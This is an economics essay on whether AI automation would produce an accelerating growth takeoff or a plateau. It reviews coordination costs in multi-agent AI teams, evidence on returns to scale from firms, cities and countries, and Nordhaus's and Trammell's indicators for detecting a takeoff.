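In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make a more formal case for central control. They start from Hayek's point that much useful knowledge is local. One of their examples is a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she left the chain. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés better if it owns them all.

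Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can process information about *C* of them. Coordination multiplies the value of extra effort by *m*, and a manager working alone could obtain a share *v* of the value that her effort has in an uncoordinated partnership with headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

$$m > \frac{N}{C}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,v\right)$$

In a chain of 100 cafés with *v* at 0.2, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable to meet this condition if headquarters can keep track of only ten cafés. If it can keep track of all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough.

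AI could raise *C* by processing more information at once. It could also turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can own. In the model, this second change is essential, because managers should keep their cafés if their knowledge can't be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. In an early example from the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to direct when each shop mixed dough, called in extra staff and handed out free samples.

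The model explains why the limit on firm size might rise, but it can't show that the limit would disappear. It assumes that coordination is equally valuable however many cafés are involved, and that headquarters can process information for free up to its capacity.

### One mind instead of many

A single larger AI might not need to communicate as much. In his interview with Epoch AI, Philip Trammell gives the example of someone who has to explain an argument in an email and then discuss it on a video call. An AI might write the email faster, but she would have to learn its wording before the call, so she saves time by writing it herself. The gains from combining tasks in this way are limited by how much work one person can do, and a larger AI system could combine far more.

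Trammell uses pay for long hours as a rough measure of the gain from having one person do work that could be split between two. In professions such as investment banking, he says, an 80-hour week pays more than twice as much as a 40-hour week, but less than four times. If someone could earn $100,000 for the shorter week and $250,000 for the longer one, the $50,000 above double pay would reflect that gain. He concludes that the gain is real, but that most of the extra output comes from doing more work.

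This is loose evidence, since firms may also pay for long hours to attract their most ambitious employees. The measure could also be too low. Trammell's interviewer objected that sharing knowledge across a whole economy might bring much more than having one person work double the hours. Trammell accepted that the gain might be somewhat larger, though he suspects the banker's pay is close to an upper limit.

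### Train once, deploy many

A developer can train an AI model once and run any number of copies, while a country has to train each surgeon separately. Epoch AI argues from two assumptions that this copying gives AI increasing returns to scale.

Let *T* be the computation used to train a model and *I* the computation used to run it, which is called inference. The first assumption is that twice as many copies of a model produce twice as much, so output is proportional to *I*. The second is that if developers multiply *T* by *x*, they can divide *I* by *x*<sup>*c*</sup> and still get the same output.

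By the second assumption, a model with training *T* and inference *I* produces as much as a model with one unit of training and *IT*<sup>*c*</sup> units of inference. By the first, output is proportional to that amount of inference:

$$\text{Output} \propto I\,T^{c}$$

Epoch estimates that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. The example in the table uses *c* = 1. Computation is in units of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

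| Training | Inference | Total computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Doubling both kinds of computation quadruples output, because there are twice as many copies and each is twice as efficient. The scale exponent for computation alone is therefore 2.

An economy also needs buildings, power stations and other equipment. If a 1% increase in these raised output by 0.7%, and a 1% increase in effective AI work (*IT*) raised it by 0.3%, the scale exponent for the whole economy would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 2, or 1.3. Doubling everything would then multiply output by about 2.5. Losses from size would have to cancel the gain beyond doubling, and much more, to bring the exponent below the dividing line of roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

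Increasing returns would stop after some number of doublings, because every product must need some minimum amount of computation. A model can't write a word with less than about one operation, for example. Developers can also usually trade training against inference over only a few orders of magnitude, but Epoch shows that this limit alone doesn't matter if training and inference grow in step.

Epoch also models an economy that consists only of chips, which make more chips. It says informally that training doubles whenever the number of chips does, so the growth rate also doubles when *c* is 1. In its equations, training ends up growing with the square root of the number of chips, so growth still accelerates, but each doubling of chips raises the growth rate by only about 41%.

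All of this depends on the assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much work. That is reasonable if the copies serve separate customers, but less so if they have to work together.

### What happens when agents divide a task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of small team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with debate. Each team had the same tools and total computing budget as a single agent.

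The table compares the average success rates of the best and worst kinds of team with that of a single agent. The changes are relative, so an increase from 35% to 63% appears as +81%.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
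| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

AI agents can easily divide up financial analysis, but not planning in the video game Minecraft. To analyse a merger, one agent can read the news while another studies company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, arranging the materials and crafting the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, but only the third agent's work was necessary because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

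Teams also tended to be less useful when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45%, though teams did slightly better on office tasks than that rule suggests. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, treats the threshold as a practical guide, not a universal law. Better models may therefore need less teamwork for today's tasks, but people will presumably give them harder ones.

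Errors spread most easily when nobody checked the work. Kim and colleagues estimated an error amplification of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked separately, compared with 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These figures come from records of the agents' work and measure the extra effort that coordination failures caused. Failure rates differed much less. Teams whose agents worked separately failed 63% of tasks, compared with 54% for teams with a coordinator and 53% for single agents.

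A coordinator helps by catching mistakes, such as an agent forgetting a fact it established earlier. But more elaborate arrangements create new problems. Misunderstandings and conflicts over who should do what affected 1.8% of the work in teams with only a coordinator and 12.4% in teams that also used direct discussion.

### Waiting for the previous step

Even perfect communication can't speed up work that has to happen in order. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among *n* agents and the rest can't, the most they can speed it up is

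$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

Under Amdahl's law in computer science, the part of a job that can't be divided among workers limits how much faster extra workers can finish it. When 90% of a job is divisible, five AI agents can finish it at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast. When only half is divisible, five agents can finish it at most 1.7 times as fast as one, and no number can finish it more than twice as fast.

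*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of up to five agents. The experimenters gave each team twenty small programming jobs and varied how many depended on earlier ones. As the law predicts, teams gained most when the jobs were independent, though they usually fell short of the theoretical maximum.

Team speed also depended on who assigned the jobs. When the experimenters assigned them in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own jobs, the median was 0.88, slower than one agent working alone. Agents overwrote each other's files or started jobs before the necessary earlier work was finished. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

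Letting agents choose their work had one advantage, in that quick agents could take over from slow ones. But both kinds of team used much more text than a single agent. On jobs whose steps mostly had to be done in order, teams with assigned work used nearly six times as much text as a single agent and were only 13% faster.

Other experiments give different answers about the best team size. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that performance can rise with the number of agents and then fall. On logic problems, the accuracy of one open model fell by about 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), larger teams generally did better on research tasks, but a team of five agents with a shared history overtook a team of seven after about five tasks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports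 that efficiency per agent improves and then declines as teams grow, and proposes limiting which agents talk to each other.

### Larger firms or smaller ones?

AI could also reduce the need for large firms. If AI agents can find suppliers, compare offers and negotiate contracts cheaply, a company has less reason to do everything itself. The term "Coasean singularity" describes an extreme case in which using markets becomes so cheap that much of the work done inside firms moves to markets.

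As with Coase's telephone, AI's effect on firm size depends on whether it reduces the cost of market deals or the cost of managing transactions inside the firm by more. In the earlier example, a firm stopped growing at about a thousand transactions, when managing one more cost as much as a $10 market deal. If AI cut the cost of a market deal to $4 but left management costs unchanged, the firm would shrink to about a hundred transactions. If both costs fell by 60%, its size would stay the same.

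Patel expects larger companies, since a company that can copy its best workers has little reason to pay another company's profit margin. But he doubts that one company would take over the whole economy, because internal plans can drift from what customers want, and profits and losses reveal this more reliably than a company's own judgement. He also expects the conflict between managers and shareholders to worsen, because AI managers would know almost everything about the company while its owners would know no more than they do now.

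Whether agents coordinate inside a firm or through a market matters little for the economy as a whole. Growth would slow only if the cheaper of the two methods became more expensive as the economy expanded.

### Which costs would remain?

Some coordination costs clearly arise because workers are human. A company can't copy its best manager, new employees take years to learn their trade, and people read and speak slowly. Conflicts of interest also arise largely because people have separate lives and ambitions. But the experiment with o3 shows that developers would have to train AI workers to cooperate.

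Any workers who divide a task also have to wait for earlier steps, keep shared files consistent and find out what the others have done. Faster machines spend less time on this but can't avoid it. Distance adds further delay, because no signal travels faster than light. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that machines may have to make their own decisions when they need to react within milliseconds or are as far from headquarters as a rover on Mars. They also expect agents to need some freedom to deal with events that no contract covers.

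Copies may have a disadvantage that people lack. If one copy overlooks something, the others probably will too, so a hundred copies may add little to the judgement of one. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and in some cases that number can stop rising as the team grows. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr, but he expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually.

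The experiments add agents to a fixed task, whereas a growing economy also has more tasks, so none of them measures returns to scale for an economy. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and one of those hours can't be split among agents. A thousand agents working on that job still need more than an hour, but a thousand agents with a job each can finish a thousand jobs in ten hours. If most new work consists of separate jobs, poor teamwork hardly limits growth. It becomes a serious obstacle only if larger economies need larger teams.

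Becker and Murphy's model offers a rough way to judge how serious these coordination costs are. Its parameter β measures how steeply coordination costs per worker rise with team size. In the teams that Kim and colleagues studied, the total number of steps rose roughly with the number of agents to the power 1.72, which implies a β of about 0.7 if all the steps count as coordination. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, the amount of text rises with the square of team size, which implies a β of 1. Both values are below 1.25, the threshold under which the economy in the earlier example took off instead of levelling off.

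These estimates are unreliable because the first comes from averages for a few small teams, and both include useful work as well as coordination. More importantly, agents coordinate using computation that could have gone into other work, so their coordination costs may resemble the time people spend in meetings more than freight charges. In that case, the economy in the example levels off whatever the value of β, unless technology keeps improving.

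## What do firms, cities and countries of different sizes show?

Economists compare firms, cities and countries of different sizes because nobody can double an economy while holding its technology fixed. Many of the results can be expressed as a scale exponent, which is 1 if size makes no difference.

### The cost of running a larger firm

Hubmer and his coauthors estimated returns to scale from the tax records of 620,000 Canadian companies between 2001 and 2019, then checked the pattern in US factories and eleven European countries. They estimated an average exponent of 0.96 in Canada, so a firm that doubles its workers, equipment and purchases sells about 95% more. A tenth of firms have exponents below 0.92, and another tenth have exponents above 1.

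With an exponent of 0.96, the cost curve is nearly flat. Unit cost rises by about 3% when output doubles and by 21% when output grows a hundredfold. Coordination problems of the kind Williamson described may well contribute to this rise, but their effect is small on average.

The average could still understate the losses for a whole economy. Purchases from other firms account for 0.59 of the 0.96, and workers and capital for the other 0.37. If every firm in a closed economy doubled its workers and capital, each could buy more from the others only to the extent that the others produced more. The small losses would then add up along the supply chain, and total output would rise by 87%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.90. That exponent is still well above the 0.67 to 0.78 needed to prevent a takeoff, and an economy can avoid most of the loss by adding firms instead of enlarging them.

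In the Canadian data, the top 5% of firms in an industry have roughly constant returns to scale, with an exponent 0.08 higher than that of the bottom half. But these firms mostly had more scalable technologies to begin with. When Hubmer and colleagues grouped firms by technology, differences between the groups explained 83% of the variation in returns to scale. A corner shop that grew a thousandfold without changing how it worked would probably do much worse than a supermarket chain of the same size.

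Older research on whole industries gives similar figures. In *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production*, Basu and Fernald (1995) found constant or slightly decreasing returns in a typical US industry. They doubted the estimates of decreasing returns, because a competitive firm with an exponent of 0.8 would keep a fifth of its revenue as profit, and actual profits are small.

Basu and Fernald also found that estimates of returns to scale tend to rise when the data cover larger parts of the economy. If links between firms became a heavy burden at large scale, the estimates might be expected to fall. But the rise may come from more productive firms growing faster than others. Suppose one firm makes two units per worker, another makes one, and each has 100 workers. If the more productive firm hires 100 more, the industry's workforce grows by 50% and its output by 67%, although neither firm has increasing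 returns. Basu and Fernald thought differences of this kind could explain the pattern.

### Firm sizes do not cluster around a best size

*U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) shows that American firms in 1997 did not cluster around any one size, as they should have if most firms had the same best size. Each row in the table covers firms about three times as large as those in the row above.

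| Employees (rounded) | Number of US firms (rounded) | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 40 | 575,000 | |
| 40 to 120 | 190,000 | 33% |
| 120 to 360 | 54,000 | 28% |
| 360 to 1,100 | 15,000 | 28% |
| 1,100 to 3,300 | 4,900 | 33% |
| 3,300 to 9,800 | 1,700 | 34% |
| 9,800 to 30,000 | 610 | 37% |
| 30,000 to 89,000 | 180 | 29% |
| 89,000 to 266,000 | 48 | 27% |
| 266,000 to 797,000 | 6 | 13% |

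Each row except the last has roughly a third as many firms as the row before it. Axtell concluded that firm sizes follow Zipf's law, under which the chance that a firm exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to that size.

The law has not held up well. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, used confidential census records and found that a lognormal curve fits better. Under a lognormal curve, each doubling in size leaves a smaller fraction of firms than the doubling before. *Heavy Tailed, but not Zipf* reaches a similar conclusion, even for very large firms.

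That faster decline doesn't show that size hurts firms. Axtell notes that a lognormal curve also appears if each firm's percentage growth is random and unrelated to its size. A mixture of industries with very different best sizes could also produce a smooth curve. So the counts rule out little beyond a single best size for all firms.

Enormous differences in firm size fit well with returns to scale just below 1, because small differences in productivity then have large effects on size. With an exponent of 0.96, a firm that is 10% more productive than a competitor will grow almost eleven times as large.

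### What is slowing firms down?

A limit on the whole economy might slow all firms at once. Fort and her coauthors, who found that patents per unit of research are rising, also split the sales growth of US patenting firms into a part predicted by their new patents, a part predicted by hiring, and a remainder. The remainder is mostly trends common to all the firms in each five-year period.

Sales grew 70 points between 1977 and 2017. New patents predicted 19 of those points, hiring predicted 26, and neither predicted the remaining 25. In the last ten of those years, patents still added about 4 points, but the part that neither predicted subtracted about 4. The link between patents and productivity did not weaken either. In the late 1970s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–2017, it had 3.7 points more.

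Something other than a shortage of ideas therefore seems to be slowing firms' growth, though patents cover only some ideas and the estimates do not prove cause and effect. The data also leave out sales by American companies' foreign operations.

The timing is evidence against size as the cause. The common trend in sales per worker rose until the early 1990s and then fell, while the economy grew for most of the period. Part of the rise is an artefact, because the census only began to cover finance in 1992. Even so, if the loss depended on size alone, it should have steadily worsened as the economy grew.

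*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, where one of Fort's coauthors works, suggests three other causes. Ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower workforce growth may have reduced the number of start-ups, and established firms may use political connections to hold off competitors. Only the third resembles the limits discussed earlier, and it is closer to Olson's argument about ageing economies than to arguments about large ones.

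### How much more do people produce in larger cities?

Cities provide better evidence on whether size helps or hurts many separate firms working near one another. *The Role of Urban Agglomerations for Economic and Productivity Growth*, by Ahrend, Lembcke and Schumann, reports that OECD metropolitan areas with a 1% larger population have 0.12% higher output per worker. That gives an exponent of 1.12 for total output, if buildings and machines grow along with the population.

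Much of the difference exists because skilled people move to large cities. A surgeon who leaves a small town for London raises London's average output per worker and lowers the town's, even if she performs the same operations. When Ahrend and colleagues compare similar workers, the gain from a 1% larger population falls to between 0.02% and 0.05%.

Donovan, Graaff and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling urban advantages*, combined 6,684 estimates from 294 studies in 54 countries. They found that researchers were more likely to publish large effects, and estimated that the effect is likely between 0.015 and 0.039. Duranton and Puga (2023), in *Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications*, distinguish between the immediate gain in earnings from working in a larger US city and the gain over time as people learn more there.

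| Estimate | Exponent for total output | Extra output or earnings per worker when a city doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Ahrend and colleagues, all workers | 1.12 | 8.7% |
| Ahrend and colleagues, similar workers | 1.02–1.05 | 1.4–3.5% |
| Donovan and colleagues | 1.015–1.039 | 1.0–2.7% |
| Duranton and Puga, immediate | 1.04 | 2.8% |
| Duranton and Puga, after learning | 1.08 | 5.7% |

Poorer countries may gain more from denser cities. *Measuring the Benefits of Spatial Concentration* reports estimates of 12% for India, 17% for six African countries and 19% for China, compared with 4–5% in rich countries. These figures are the extra wages associated with doubling a city's density, assuming a straight-line relationship; the proper calculation for China gives 14%. But Donovan and colleagues found no large differences between most countries. They also found that studies with more detailed data on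 workers tend to give smaller estimates, so the high figures may partly reflect who lives in the cities.

All these exponents are above 1, but they exclude most of the costs of living in a large city. Duranton and Puga estimate that commuting and housing costs rise by about 0.07% when a city's population rises by 1%, and that congestion adds about another 0.04%. Doubling the city's population would then raise these costs by about 8%. If these costs took up 30% of income, the increase would equal 2.4% of income, which is nearly all of the immediate gain in earnings but less than half of the gain after learning. Some of the higher rent is income for landowners, not a loss to the economy.

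### A best size for cities

Vernon Henderson's *The Sizes and Types of Cities* (1974) explains city size as a balance between two effects. People produce more when they work near others in the same industry, but larger cities have longer commutes and more expensive land. The best size leaves people with the most after they pay for housing and commuting. This size differs between industries, so it may be smaller for a textile town than for a financial centre.

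In a made-up example, a city of one million people has output of 100 units per person and commuting and housing costs of 10 units per person. Each 1% increase in population raises output per person by 0.05% and these costs per person by 0.5%.

| Population | Output per person | Urban costs per person | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 93.3 | 5.0 | 88.3 |
| 500,000 | 96.6 | 7.1 | 89.5 |
| 1 million | 100.0 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
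| 2 million | 103.5 | 14.1 | 89.4 |
| 4 million | 107.2 | 20.0 | 87.2 |
| 10 million | 112.2 | 31.6 | 80.6 |

In this example, the best city size is one million people, but a city twice or half that size loses less than 1%. The example's costs rise much more steeply than Duranton and Puga estimate, so being somewhat too large or too small probably matters even less in practice.

A country of ten million people would do best with ten of these cities. If its population doubled, it could build ten more, and total output after urban costs would also double. So even though each city has a best size, the exponent for the country stays at 1 as long as there are good places to put new cities.

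Real cities do not reliably reach their best size. Duranton and Puga argue that existing residents use planning rules to keep newcomers out, because each newcomer adds to their housing and commuting costs. In their simulation, relaxing the rules in seven large US cities raised those cities' populations by 21% on average, and New York's by 38%. National output rose by 8%. Much of the extra output went on the costs of larger cities, but consumption still rose by 2% and people were better off on average. The largest American cities therefore seem to be smaller than would be best for the country, which suggests that size is not yet holding the economy back.

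### Are larger countries richer?

Switzerland has about nine million people and the United States about 340 million, and both are among the richest countries in the world per person. India has four times as many people as the United States and is far poorer. In *Size Really Doesn't Matter* (2006), the economist Andrew Rose compared 200 countries over forty years and found no systematic link between population and income per person. Taken at face value, this means that total output is proportional to population, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of 1.

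Trade makes comparing large and small countries much less informative than it looks. A Swiss drug company sells to the whole world and buys equipment from other countries, so it has most of the advantages of a large economy even though Switzerland is small. Switzerland would presumably be much poorer if it had to make everything for itself. Alberto Alesina, Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg found that a large population helped growth mainly in countries that traded little. Comparing countries that trade can show whether large states have special problems, but not what would happen if the world economy doubled.

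Alesina and Spolaore's *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997) explains what problems a country might face as it gets larger. A larger country can spread the cost of an army, a legal system or a tax office over more people. But its people also want more varied things from their government, so its policies are, on average, further from what each person would have chosen.

Suppose public goods cost a country $40 billion a year whatever its size, disagreement costs each person $100 for every million inhabitants, and everyone earns $40,000.

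| Population | Public goods, per person | Disagreement, per person | Left over, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $4,000 | $1,000 | $35,000 |
| 20 million | $2,000 | $2,000 | $36,000 |
| 40 million | $1,000 | $4,000 | $35,000 |
| 80 million | $500 | $8,000 | $31,500 |

In this model, the best size is 20 million. The first doubling from there gives an exponent of 0.96, the second gives 0.85, and a third would give 0.59. The model can therefore produce losses large enough to matter, which most of the evidence on firms and cities does not show.

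Disagreement may not limit an automated economy, though. In the model, disagreement rises because the population grows, but adding machines doesn't add voters. If output grew tenfold with the same population, people's preferences would be no more varied than before, unless new technologies gave them new things to disagree about. Countries can also reduce disagreement by leaving schools and policing to regions, or by splitting up, which costs less when the parts can still trade with one another. And much of the harm from disagreement is dissatisfaction, which GDP doesn't measure.

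### Do the gains from specialisation run out?

Trade between similar countries gives another way to measure the advantages of size. If two countries have much the same climate, resources and skills, most of their gains from trade must come from serving a larger market together.

In his interview with Epoch AI, Philip Trammell says that standard estimates of the long-run gains from trade between the United States and Canada are perhaps a few percent of GDP. Suddenly cutting off trade would do more harm than this at first, because firms would have to rebuild their supply chains. Oil is an exception, since a country with no oil gains a great deal from importing it, whatever its size.

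The exponent is 1.04 if doubling the market raises output per person by 3%, but only about 1.01 if Canada gains that 3% from joining a market more than nine times its own size. Borders and distance still limit Canada's trade with that market, so a full merger might bring a somewhat larger gain.

Trammell reports that economists tend to think the gains from specialisation continue until an economy is about the size of a small city or small country, after which returns to scale are roughly constant. A town of 100 people can support only one kind of barber and one kind of restaurant. A city can support many kinds, but merging two large cities adds little variety.

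He finds this pattern suspicious because, out of all the ways to organise production, it would be a strange coincidence if the gains stopped at the size of a small modern city. His theory is that specialities take a long time to develop. Medieval universities had about four kinds of academic, and adding more people to those four groups would mostly have duplicated work. The gains came later, as people created fields such as molecular biology. Population and cities grew very quickly over the past century, so there may be many specialities that nobody has developed yet.

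If Trammell is right, measurements taken soon after an economy grows will understate the benefits of size, and the understatement would be larger for an economy doubling every few years. He calls this a pet theory, and it is hard to test because new specialities usually arrive together with new technology.

### Larger populations and faster progress

Evidence from cities and trade shows how size affects output at a given level of technology. Over longer periods, size may also affect how quickly technology improves. Michael Kremer studied this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which covers a million years.

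Kremer assumed that before modern times, better technology mostly led to more people instead of richer ones, so population growth can be used to estimate technological progress, which nobody recorded. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people should improve technology twice as fast. World population did grow faster as it got larger, until people began having fewer children in the twentieth century.

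He also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, the largest region, had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. This order fits the theory, but there are only a few cases, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

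Kremer's result concerns the speed of progress, so it cannot be converted into a scale exponent, but it does bear on the argument about limits. Because land was fixed, twice as many people produced less than twice as much food at any given level of technology. Growth accelerated anyway because more people had more ideas. On Kremer's account, growth has therefore already accelerated once with a scale exponent below 1.

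In two papers from 1995, Charles Jones tested growth models in which doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of productivity growth, and found that modern data did not fit them. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million in 1987. The models implied that this should have raised growth from 2% a year to about 10%. Growth did not rise at all, and Jones found much the same in other rich countries.

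The two results are compatible if ideas have become harder to find since Kremer's period, or if something else, such as faster displacement of old products, now offsets much of the extra research. Neither result shows that size slows progress, though Jones's could in principle hide such an effect if the benefits of more research happened to cancel it out. The entropy estimates of Sequeira and colleagues have the same problem.

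### A century and a half at 2%

The steadiness of American growth may be the strongest evidence against a nearby limit. Income per person grew roughly 2% a year for 150 years, rising almost twentyfold, while the population grew more than eightfold, so the economy is now about 170 times as large. If there is a size at which growth in the whole economy starts to falter, the United States has not reached it.

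A constant, milder loss from size would be much harder to see, because technology improved the whole time. If capital grew as fast as output and receives a third of income, with labour receiving the rest, combined inputs grew about 23-fold. If output rose with those inputs to the power of 0.9 instead of 1, annual growth would have been only 0.2 percentage points lower. Even an exponent of 0.7 would have lowered it by about 0.6 points, and technology could have made up for that by improving faster than anyone realised.

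But in that case, research must also have been more productive than it appeared. If technology improved by 1.9% a year rather than 1.3%, a research difficulty of 3 falls to about 2. The dividing line between fading growth and a takeoff then drops from 0.67 to about 0.5, and an exponent of 0.7 would still be above it.

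## Which measurements could tell a plateau from a takeoff?

A century and a half of steady growth cannot show how an economy would grow once machines did all the work. But other variables might change before growth does, and some should change differently depending on what is limiting growth.

### Six tests for an approaching takeoff

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that the United States was heading for a takeoff. His model combines workers with information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, growth keeps accelerating, because the economy relies more and more on information capital and some of its output is invested in more of it. With an elasticity below 1, workers continue to limit growth.

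In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the number of workers stays constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes too fast to fit on his chart after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%.

The table gives the tests and results from Nordhaus's 2017 draft.

| What should happen before a takeoff | Reason | US evidence |
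|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Otherwise workers hold back output | Close to 1, too uncertain to tell |
| Productivity growth rises | Fast-improving machines do more of the work | Peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines contribute more of the output | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows faster than output | Better machines accumulate quickly | Capital fell slowly relative to output after 1960 |
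| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Firms invest in what is improving fastest | It did, though the share of computers recently fell |
| Productivity accelerates in industries that use computers | Statistics may miss improvements in the computers themselves | No broad acceleration |

Only the tests on capital's share of income and on information capital supported a takeoff, and both variables were changing slowly. Nordhaus extended the trend in a straight line and found that capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar level.

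A straight line may be misleading, however. In his model, with a capital share of 40% and an elasticity of 1.25, the share rises only to about 40.5% if effective capital per worker grows by 10% in a year. (Effective capital counts one machine as two if it is twice as good.) The share could therefore rise by only half a point a year early in a takeoff. But output per worker would then grow by about 4% a year, much faster than it actually grew, so the slow productivity growth is better evidence against a takeoff than the slow rise in capital's share.

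Philip Trammell has since updated the tests and added a few similar variables. He told Epoch AI in an interview that all of them are as flat as they were when Nordhaus measured them. He thinks the method is sound but may give little warning, because it detects changes already under way rather than predicting them. The warning would come latest if AI first accelerated software research and only later, and suddenly, affected the rest of the economy. In a more gradual takeoff, several variables would probably start moving in the same direction well in advance.

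### Following a dollar through the supply chain

Trammell's measure, the network-adjusted capital share, could give an earlier warning. It is the share of a product's price that ends up with owners of capital once every payment is traced back through the supply chain. When someone buys a coffee, the café pays its staff, keeps some profit and spends the rest on beans, cups and electricity. The suppliers divide their revenue in the same way.

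An invented economy with two industries shows how to calculate it. For every dollar of sales, chip makers pay 30 cents to workers and 50 cents to power companies, and their owners keep 20 cents. Power companies pay 30 cents to workers and 20 cents to chip makers, and their owners keep 50 cents. If *c* and *p* are the network-adjusted shares for chips and power, then

$$c = 0.2 + 0.5p, \qquad p = 0.5 + 0.2c$$

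The solution is *c* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6, so half of every dollar spent on chips eventually goes to owners of capital.

Now suppose chip makers replace all their workers, and the 30 cents goes to the owners of the machines instead. The first equation becomes *c* = 0.5 + 0.5*p*, which gives *c* = 0.83 and *p* = 0.67. About 17 cents of every dollar spent on chips still goes to workers, because power stations employ them. Data from the chip factories alone would miss these workers. A share of 1 would mean that nobody had to work anywhere in the supply chain.

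The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes tables of what industries buy from one another, so economists can do the same calculation for the real economy. Trammell found that the shares have barely changed over time. For semiconductors, which are especially important because they could drive the automation of everything else, the share has always been about half. The detailed tables that include semiconductors appear only every five years, so a sudden change could go unnoticed for years.

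The share can also rise without automation. If a chip designer with little competition doubles its prices, its owners receive more of each dollar. Trammell regrets looking only at the United States, since countries such as Japan have automated some industries further and may give earlier evidence of what is possible.

He also describes economists who had a useful tool but drew the wrong conclusion. In eighteenth-century France, the Physiocrats made the first known table of payments between industries. But many of them believed that all real wealth came from land, so they thought the move to the cities was a mistake, just as Britain was beginning to industrialise.

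### What each explanation predicts

Debate alone has done little to settle whether a takeoff is likely. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and 80 AI experts exchanged arguments and estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster started at 5% and ended at 2.5%, while the median expert stayed at 25%. In a later study, 22 people spent between 20 and 80 hours each on the disagreement, and their forecasts didn't converge either. The essay argues that neither side has much reason to change its mind because the arguments on both sides are weak.

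Measurements could change more minds if the two sides agreed beforehand on what each result would mean. The table compares four possible futures. In the weak links column, people still do some essential tasks. In the weak demand column, the economy could produce more than it sells. The other two columns assume full automation.

| Indicator | Losses from size | Weak links | Weak demand | Takeoff |
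|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on new capital | Falls as the economy grows | Falls for tasks machines already do, stays high for automating new ones | Falls, and machines stand idle | Stays high or rises |
| Capital's share of income | Stays close to 100% | Steady, or falls if automation stops spreading | Rises at first, then may fall with profits | Rises towards 100% |
| Prices of automated goods, relative to others | Fall, then level off | Keep falling, while spending shifts to other goods | Fall when firms can't sell their output | Fall quickly, with few other goods left |
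| Coordination's share of spending | Probably rises | No clear change | No clear change | Steady or falls |
| Productivity growth per unit of research | Falls if complexity slows research | Falls if research still needs people | Little change, but firms do less research | May also fall |
| Extra output when a highly automated sector doubles its inputs | Less than double, and the loss may grow | About double | Could be double, but customers are missing | About double or more |

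The return on new capital best distinguishes a takeoff from the other three outcomes, because a takeoff requires owners to keep gaining from additional machines. Nordhaus remarks in his draft that returns would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but this doesn't fit his equations, in which output per unit of capital keeps rising. The return is hard to measure because a company's profits depend on all its machines and on how much competition it faces, while the prediction is about what one more machine would earn.

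A falling return also doesn't show why growth is slowing. Idle machines would point to weak demand. If the machines were busy but people still did essential work elsewhere, weak links would be a more likely cause.

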